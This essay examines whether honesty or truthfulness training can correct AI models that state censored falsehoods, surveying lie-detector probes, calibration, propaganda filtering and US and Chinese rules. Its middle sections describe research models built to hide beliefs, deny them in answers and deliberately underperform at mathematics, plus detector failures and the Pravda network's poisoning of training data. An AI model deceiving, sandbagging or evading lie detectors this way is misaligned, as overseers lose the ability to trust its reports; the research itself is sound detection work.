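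*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a separate "observer" role inside Qwen3.6-27B. Training rewards the observer when its answers about what the assistant will do or has done match the assistant's actual behaviour. The researchers tested it on problems such as flattery, lies under pressure and false claims to have run code. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.864 for honesty training and 0.776 for simply asking the assistant.

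Such an observer could be useful for finding out what a model believes. If it were asked which death toll the assistant would give, it would be rewarded for predicting 40. But the training checks the observer's answers against the assistant's behaviour, not against what happened at the dam. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* points out that a model's honest reports can be no better than its knowledge of itself. Its reports about the world are also limited by what it knows about the world.

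### Lie detectors on models with verified beliefs

Developers might also use a detector to find a model's lies, then train the model to stop telling them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested how well detectors work when there is good evidence of what a model believes. A model trained to say the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might be saying it by reflex. The paper examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

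Cooney and colleagues built 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each had a hidden belief or habit that it mentioned in its written reasoning but denied in its answers. One believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when the user asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

When testing the finished models, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the beliefs carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. Models that deliberately did badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

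Three of the detectors work without reading the model's reasoning. The Apollo probe examines internal activity while the model answers. The Did-You-Lie probe examines it as the model answers yes or no when asked whether it lied. The third detector is based on patterns in how strongly the model leans towards each answer to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

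| Detector | Lies that a prompt told the model to tell | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, in which GPT-5.5 Pro read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that score to having kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Such a judge would have no reasoning to read in DeepSeek-R1's stock political replies, where the reasoning is blank.

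Post-training censorship is also a trained habit, so these results are discouraging even for the easier problem of catching misreporting. But the 13 models all came from closely related Qwen models and learned from edited examples of prompted behaviour, so detectors might do better or worse on real censorship. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with a different method in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, and the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

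If a lie detector does not flag a model's answer of 40, the model may be sincere or the detector may have missed a lie. A perfect detector would show whether the model was sincere, but it would not flag a sincere error, so an auditor would still need to check the figure separately.

### Tests that leave out the model's own mistakes

Many studies of lie detection exclude sincere errors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can recognise a falsehood when a model is playing someone who believes it. The study gave three models 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Party member had to say, for example, whether British law permits only one political party. Half of the dataset's 8,916 answers come from the ordinary assistant and half from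 the characters.

To establish what the assistant believes, the researchers asked it each question five times without giving it a role. They were testing whether probes can recover knowledge that a model demonstrably has, so they discarded any question on which its answer disagreed with the known truth. This is sensible for their purpose, but it removes every case of sincere error.

Suppose researchers start with 1,000 questions and drop the 100 on which the model holds a false belief. The model's belief is true on every remaining question, so a statement contradicts that belief exactly when the statement is false. A probe that detects falsehood and a probe that detects insincerity would then get identical scores. Researchers could tell the two apart only by testing them on the discarded questions, which would include the one about the death toll at the dam if the model had learned from a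 controlled press.

Cooney and colleagues use a similar filter in their tests of prompted lying, keeping only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. MASK has no such filter, so it can record an answer as honest but inaccurate.

Even on the convenient questions, the probes had problems. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes seemed to work well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers followed instructions to play a role, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same instructions, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance. A new probe they trained partly on cases where the model's instructions required the wrong answer scored 0.98 in both tests.

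In another test, they asked simple questions, such as a sum, and required a format that the incorrect answer followed and the correct one broke. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance, evidently because they had learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. A model that gives the official account because post-training taught it to is also being obedient, so probes with this flaw might well classify its answers as honest.

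### What a wider kind of honesty could achieve

The argument so far applies only to honesty in the narrow sense. The wider sense also includes calibration and admitting ignorance. Training for it can affect a mistaken model, but the effect depends on where the developer gets the correct answers.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, trained Llama 2 models to admit ignorance. They asked a model 8,000 trivia questions, ten times each, and compared its replies with an answer key. In the simplest version of the method, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten replies was right. They then trained the model to answer the known questions correctly and decline the others. With the version that scored best on honesty, the 13-billion-parameter model declined about 68% of the questions it could not answer correctly, but also about 16% of those it had previously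 got right.

If the answer key gives 400 deaths and the model answers 40 in all ten attempts, this method teaches it to decline the question. Admitting ignorance is less useful than giving the right answer, but much better than confidently stating a falsehood. If the developer copied the key from the official press, which reports 40, the same method would reward the model for saying 40.

The model's behaviour on questions outside the training set is harder to predict. It would have to detect its ignorance from some internal sign, such as wavering between several answers. A model that is guessing may waver, but one trained on a thousand documents that give the same figure probably won't. Yang and colleagues assumed that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief. That seems reasonable for trivia,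 but when a state controls the press, a wrong answer is more likely to be a learned false belief.

Calibration could help more broadly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government's accounts of disasters are true 70% of the time and a model states each of them with 99% confidence. A common penalty for poor calibration is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

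- At 99% confidence, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99² ≈ 0.29.
- At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Training on this score would teach the model to report such accounts with about 70% confidence. If the habit carried over to the dam, the model would give 40 as the official toll and add that such figures are often wrong. The developer could make this improvement without knowing the true toll at the dam, but would need correct answers for enough other disasters to show how often the government misleads people.

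### Models that have read both accounts

A model may have learned the official account without losing the true one. Honesty training could then make its answers more or less accurate. Suppose the official death toll is 40 and the true toll is 400, and the model assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If its answers follow those probabilities, 30% of them will be true. Friedl and colleagues use a definition under which the honest answer is always the one the model considers more probable. Perfect honesty training would therefore make it answer 40 every time, and the share of true answers would fall to zero. If the probabilities were reversed, the share would rise from 70% to 100%.

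This happens because the model has to give a single figure. A model that gave both tolls and explained where each came from would convey its beliefs better and help the reader more. So the wider standard of honesty matters most when the evidence is mixed.

A model might also learn that its sources were controlled. The newspapers that reported 40 deaths may not mention censorship, but foreign articles in the same corpus could describe how the country's press works. The model could then infer that agreement among its newspapers is weak evidence. The experiments on planted facts give only modest grounds for optimism, since the models that Slocum and colleagues warned about false training mostly kept the false belief. However, that warning did not name the falsehood, and a model that had learned which newspapers took orders would have more information to work with.

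Two of the referees that Friedl and colleagues imagine show the uses and limits of distrust. One trusts linesmen who are sometimes mistaken, and so makes honest calls that are occasionally wrong, though nobody else in the same position could do better. Another has linesmen who are always right but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, and so honestly disallows a good goal. The model is in a similar position to the trusting referee, and more suspicion would help it. But a model that distrusted every government would reject many correct death tolls. Even well-founded distrust would give it reason to think only that 40 might be wrong, and it would still need a source for the figure of 400.

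### Why a censor might move to pretraining

Honesty training works best against censorship that a developer adds in post-training, because the model still holds the facts. If outsiders can use honesty training to recover those facts, a censor has a reason to remove them before post-training. The model would then believe the falsehoods it states. Evans and colleagues called this "strategic delusion" and feared that requiring honesty could encourage it.

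In the worked example, *k* was 0.9 and post-training held true answers down to 36%. Once honesty training raises *h* to 1, the censor can return to 36% only by lowering *k* to 0.36. To do that, the censor would have to remove or outweigh the truth on more than half of the questions whose answers the model used to know.

Such a change could also look like progress to a regulator or customer who tested only for honesty. Suppose the censor leaves the post-training alone, so *h* stays at 0.4, but lowers *k* from 0.9 to 0.2. The share of answers that match the model's beliefs rises from 46% to 88%, while the share of true answers falls from 36% to 8%.

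The incentive applies only where someone outside the censor's control can retrain or probe the model. It is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, such as the Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues retrained. If a company runs a chatbot on its own computers for domestic users, the state can supervise the post-training and filter the answers, and nobody else can apply honesty training. Post-training is also cheaper and easier to adjust than pretraining, so a censor content to control domestic services has little reason to switch to pretraining.

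There is no good evidence that any state has yet filtered pretraining data in response to honesty training. China's rules on pretraining data cannot be an example, since their first draft dates from March 2024, long before Casademunt and colleagues published their results. The rules show that a government may want to filter pretraining text for other reasons. By February 2026, the filtering had not removed the best-known facts from the largest Qwen model.

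The same shift could happen without anyone planning it. If buyers and regulators rejected models that misreport but accepted those that are sincerely mistaken, developers would gradually abandon the kinds of censorship that honesty tests can catch. Some of the models left on the market would have passed because they had never learned the censored facts, and their developers might not know what was missing.

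## What could correct such a model, and who would decide what is true?

Correcting a sincerely mistaken model requires either new evidence or a better way of weighing the evidence it already has. Developers and users can supply both by several methods, but a state can obstruct each method, and most eventually require someone to decide which account is right.

### Consulting outside sources

The simplest remedy is to give the model outside sources without changing the model itself. Before answering a question about the dam, a chatbot could search the web, find a survivors' association's list of 400 names, and base its answer on that list.

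There is reasonable evidence that this works. Slocum and colleagues' models often gave up a planted falsehood when a search returned the truth, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use missing facts once they were given them. But the correction lasts only as long as the document is in the conversation, so the next user who asks without a search gets the figure of 40 again. A model that defers to good search results may also defer to bad ones, so, as Evans and colleagues point out, retrieval moves much of the problem to building reliable sources.

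A state can block sources that could correct a model at home, as China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia, and try to outnumber them abroad. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda, which a French government agency exposed in 2024. Later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles from the network that year and concluded that it apparently aimed to flood AI training data rather than reach human readers. In an audit of ten leading chatbots, about a third of the responses repeated the network's false stories. Such pages can reach a chatbot through training or search, so the same campaign can both give a model a false belief and contaminate the search results that might have corrected it.

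### Reasoning that challenges the model's own beliefs

A model might also correct itself if it could treat its own beliefs as open to doubt. The blog post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* calls this ability truth-seeking. Its example is an imaginary chatbot from 1543, LatGPT, trained on vast amounts of church text. A user asks whether Copernicus is right that the earth goes round the sun, and LatGPT could respond in three ways.

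- It thinks Copernicus is probably right but expects the user, a clergyman, to be angry, so it answers that the theory is false. This is dishonest.
- It reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope and must be false, and gives that answer. This is honest but not truth-seeking.
- It reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope and that the theory fits past observations better. It answers that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts new ones. This is honest and truth-seeking.

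Honesty training could help in the first case but not in the second. In the third, LatGPT gets further with the same church texts because it gives more weight to observations than to authority, but it needs some observations to work with. A model that had read only official reports about the dam would need something comparable, such as the hospital's budget, before doubting those reports could lead it to a different conclusion.

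A model that doubted everything would reject true beliefs as well as false ones. The post considers requiring that a model change its beliefs only in the direction of the truth, but this again raises the question of how to define truth. Instead, it lists seven failures of truth-seeking and tries to measure each one: hiding confusion, avoiding offence at the expense of evidence, repeating common wisdom, confirmation bias, reasoning towards the user's opinion, holding inconsistent beliefs, and being too vague to be proved wrong. The measures showed promise for all but the last.

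The measure of confirmation bias is especially useful here because it needs no correct answers. If a model weighs evidence properly, nobody should be able to predict from its starting belief which way its reasoning will move it. On average, the belief after reasoning should equal the belief before:

average of (belief after), given (belief before) = belief before

Suppose a model starts out 80% sure of the official account on many questions and, after reasoning, is 90% sure on average. An observer could have predicted that rise from the starting figure alone, so the reasoning is biased towards what the model already believed. According to the post, models with more of this bias also do worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers. Removing the bias wouldn't necessarily correct a false belief, because if all the evidence a model has learned supports a toll of 40, it will still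 believe that figure after unbiased reasoning.

The consistency measure could do harm when a state controls the training data. It tests how well a second model can predict one answer from the first model's other answers, on the theory that consistent beliefs are more likely to be true. That is sensible when errors are scattered, but a government that scripts its press produces consistent falsehoods. A model that had learned the whole official history might score better than one also trained on some dissenting accounts.

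Training for truth-seeking has had mixed results. In one method, researchers listed the considerations in a human's answer and rewarded the model for each one it mentioned, without penalising extra considerations or a different conclusion. This greatly improved performance on other subjects and other measures. Rewarding accurate forecasts with the Brier score also improved forecasting. But combining the two methods worked poorly. In a wider comparison, training on one measure had no effect or did harm on another about half the time. Only changes to the model's instructions helped on all measures. The post reporting the study describes it as preliminary.

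Evidence from planted beliefs is less encouraging, because these beliefs rarely gave way when Slocum and colleagues let a model reason for longer. A state can also block this remedy fairly easily. It can remove relevant observations from the training text and have the developer reward reasoning that treats official sources as the best evidence.

### Comparing languages and models

Users who don't know the truth can still check for errors by asking one model the same question in several languages, or by asking several models. If a chatbot gives a death toll of 40 in the national language and 400 in English, at least one answer is wrong. Waight and colleagues made this kind of comparison systematically in 37 countries, but they measured favourability rather than accuracy.

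Comparing models works best when their mistakes are independent. Suppose three models each give the wrong answer to 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail together:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three models each misjudge whether a claim is true 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three learned from the same newspapers and make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement only makes the error look better supported. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that when groups of AI systems judge truth, individual biases tend to cancel out while shared ones remain. Independent models are probably hardest to find in languages such as Turkmen, where every developer has to draw on the same small body of web text.

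Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model will ever be neutral, so they want to preserve a variety of models, just as societies value a variety of newspapers. But a state can keep foreign models out, as China does, leaving its citizens with only domestic models to compare. A state with a large market can also influence models used elsewhere, because a company that wants to sell there has to follow the local rules and may apply them to all its users to avoid the expense of maintaining separate versions.

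### Publishing the sources

If developers published what they trained on, outsiders could estimate how much of it was state media before testing the model. Researchers can already do this for open collections of web text. Ball and Hackemann propose that developers release their data and methods at least to independent auditors, and suggest building on the EU's AI Act, which already requires some disclosure to the authorities.

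Because so many other sites copy state-coordinated text, a list of web domains would miss most of it, so auditors need to search the text itself. Even a complete record of the training data, which might show a thousand articles that report 40 deaths, cannot show the articles that frightened editors decided not to print.

Disclosure can help a developer decide what to add or remove, and help users see which subjects to check elsewhere, but it doesn't correct a model on its own. It is of little use when the developer is beyond the reach of the law, or when the developer's own government is responsible for the distortion. For such cases, Ball and Hackemann want standard tests of censorship and political bias that work without the developer's cooperation. They note that most existing tests cover only particular countries or the divide between left and right.

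### Filtering out propaganda

A developer who knows that part of a corpus is propaganda can remove it before training, so that the false belief never forms. Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. As far as they know, they were the first to filter state propaganda from a language model's training data in this way.

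They first excluded blacklisted websites in every language. The law required some of these exclusions, since the EU has prohibited the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022, and national regulators such as Latvia's have added others. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they sorted that text into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

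Bergmanis and colleagues filtered only the Russian text by topic because of Russian law. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been a crime since March 2022, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Later legislation in effect criminalised public statements on LGBT rights that depart from the state's position. They argue that Russian text on these subjects is therefore likely to give a single, state-approved view because the law suppresses other views, not because Russians agree. People writing in the corpus's other languages can and do disagree publicly on these subjects.

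This is a good reason to distrust the text, but the filter sorts documents by subject, not by truth. Along with the propaganda, it would presumably remove the Russian documents most likely to contradict the official account, such as an exiled journalist's report from the front, a historian's study of Stalin's purges or a gay Russian's memoir. The developers acknowledge that they may lose social and cultural nuance, such as public discussion in forums. The model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish or English text, but it will know less about how Russians who oppose the war write about it.

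Nobody knows how well TildeOpen's filter worked. The developers did not test the model for political bias, because suitable tests do not exist for most of its languages. They also lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter for comparison. They warn that TildeOpen may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

A state could get around such a filter by spreading its claims through unlisted websites and documents on harmless subjects. Inside its own borders, it can take over the filter. China's data standards also work by deleting text according to its source and topic, and the procedure does not show whether the person using it is removing lies or protecting them. To its credit, Tilde published what it removed and why, so outsiders can object.

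### Training on labelled truth

A developer could instead train the model directly for truthfulness, which, unlike honesty training, can correct sincere errors. Evans and colleagues suggest giving more weight to textbooks and scientific papers in the training text, adding notes on which statements are true, and rewarding a model when careful human judges find its statements accurate.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide which statements are true. An honesty test such as MASK avoids this by comparing a model's statements only with the model's own beliefs. A truthfulness test has to compare them with the facts, which in practice means with what somebody has concluded the facts are.

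Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution to judge truthfulness. Certifiers would examine a system before its release and decide whether it was reliably truthful. Adjudicators would rule on particular statements after release, when somebody complained. Other organisations could try to provoke deployed systems into stating falsehoods and publish the results, much as consumer groups test products. Any of these bodies might belong to the government or the industry, or be decentralised like Wikipedia.

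Adjudicators would penalise only negligent falsehoods, meaning those an AI system could feasibly have recognised as false at the time. In one version of the proposal, human evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the developer is at fault only if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and evaluators who have seen the burial records give "40 people died" a score of 0.05. If the benchmark systems learned from the same national press as the developer's model, they might give it 0.9, and the developer would not be at fault. Adjudicators could avoid this by using benchmark systems trained on foreign sources, if they were free to do so.

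Under the proposal, evaluators would penalise overconfidence on questions they could not settle, but allow almost any opinion that came with suitable caveats. For example, a model could say that the earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that nearly all scientists disagree.

### When the judges are wrong or captured

Because no institution can observe truth directly, a standard of truthfulness in practice measures what evaluators find credible after looking at the evidence. What competent and free evaluators find credible is usually true. When credibility and truth differ, training favours whatever convinces the evaluators, and a certificate of truthfulness makes users trust the result more. Developers and governments could also deceive in ways the standard does not cover. For example, every sentence a model writes could pass inspection even though the model never mentions that officials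 ignored an engineer's warnings.

Evaluators also make honest mistakes. They choose which statements to check, which experts to believe and how literally to read a claim, and each choice can introduce bias. Evans and colleagues imagine a public health agency that wants to use AI in mid-2020 to tell people that Covid-19 is airborne. The claim was correct, but the agency might have struggled to get it past a strict standard at the time. A few conspicuous errors aren't enough to judge the institution by, because the fair comparison is with the errors people would make without it. Most questions people ask about science or everyday life are also uncontroversial, and a fallible judge could still improve a model's answers to them.

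Political capture is a more serious danger, because a captured institution errs deliberately, on the subjects that matter most to whoever controls it. Evans and colleagues raise this worry themselves and compare the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In their scenario, politicians appoint sympathetic judges, who make biased rulings. Later judges follow those precedents or rely on AI systems that the first judges certified as truthful, so the bias outlasts the people who introduced it. Captured certifiers could insist on "brainwashed" systems, and captured adjudicators could censor individual claims.

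The proposed safeguards for bodies that rule on what is true are to base rulings on evidence instead of precedent, keep them open to revision, and have several bodies or a decentralised one. Evans and colleagues worry that having more bodies makes it more likely that at least one will be captured. But where capture is common, it is more important that at least one stays free. If each body has a 60% chance of being captured, independently of the others, a single body has a 40% chance of staying free, while the chance that at least one of five stays free is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The public would still have to work out which bodies were free, and the calculation no longer holds if one government can capture all five at once, as it could within its own territory.

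### Governments that already define truthful AI

Both China and the United States already have official rules on how truthful AI models should be. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers must make their output more accurate and reliable and their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. As Ball and Hackemann describe them, the measures also require output to align with "socialist core values". The detailed standards that followed in November 2025 set numerical limits for forbidden content but give no method for checking whether data are true, so the demand for socialist values is easier to enforce.

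The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

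Much of the first principle would suit any standard of truthfulness, and the order cites a real kind of error, in which an image model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The second principle is harder to apply neutrally because the order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Research can at least partly answer whether unconscious bias affects hiring, so an official might have to decide whether a model's answer reports a finding or promotes a dogma.

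OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, has since applied the order to procurement. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and to let staff report outputs that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance mainly requires vendors to disclose how they built, trained and modified their models, and bans no particular model. The guidance also exempts national security systems and freely licensed open-source models.

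The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has drafted stricter terms, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) ("Trump government fights 'woke AI' bias, tech industry questions whether it can be regulated"). Vendors would have to accept government testing and could lose their contracts if they failed. An industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI objected that the standards were vague and that no language model could be perfectly accurate. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates and a memo describing compliance as mandatory, though Pentagon components can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

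AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) described the order as mimicking China's state-driven approach. Each government does combine a demand for accuracy with its own political test, but the two sets of rules differ greatly in scope.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies offering AI services to the public | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
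| What the political test covers | A long list, including harm to the national image, with no exception for true statements | Answers manipulated in favour of "ideological dogmas", with DEI the only one named |
| Main method of checking | Limits on training sources, keyword lists and test questions | Documents from the vendor; the purchasing agency has proposed tests |
| Cost of failing | Difficulty registering the service | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

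An American company can decline federal business and sell the same model to everyone else. Ball and Hackemann also expect the US constitution to prevent the government, at least legally, from imposing censorship or dictating what models say. But the government is a large customer, and a company that doesn't want to maintain a separate version for it may change the one the public uses.

Evans and colleagues suggest a useful warning sign: rules that stop AI systems from expressing certain opinions, however carefully qualified. China's rules do this. The text of the American order does not, because it allows partisan judgements that users request or can readily see. The order's effect will depend largely on how agencies test for neutrality.

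### With and without an arbiter

Honesty training doesn't need an arbiter of truth, but it leaves a model's false beliefs in place. Truthfulness training can correct them, but only if the arbiter is right. The table shows how each kind of training would affect a model's answer about the dam if it worked perfectly. It assumes that an independent arbiter could establish the true toll and that the honesty training compared the model only with itself.

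| | The model has learned that 400 died | The model has learned only the official figure of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | 400 | 40 |
| Truthfulness training, independent arbiter | 400 | 400 |
| Truthfulness training, arbiter controlled by the state | 40 | 40 |

Truthfulness training works at least as well as honesty training for both models when the arbiter is independent. If the government controls the arbiter, truthfulness training doesn't correct the mistaken model's answer, and it makes the model that knew better give a false one. Governments that control the press are also the most likely to appoint the arbiter, so truthfulness training is least safe where false beliefs most need correcting. If some evidence of the 400 deaths has reached developers abroad, they are in a better position, because they can choose judges whom that government does not control.
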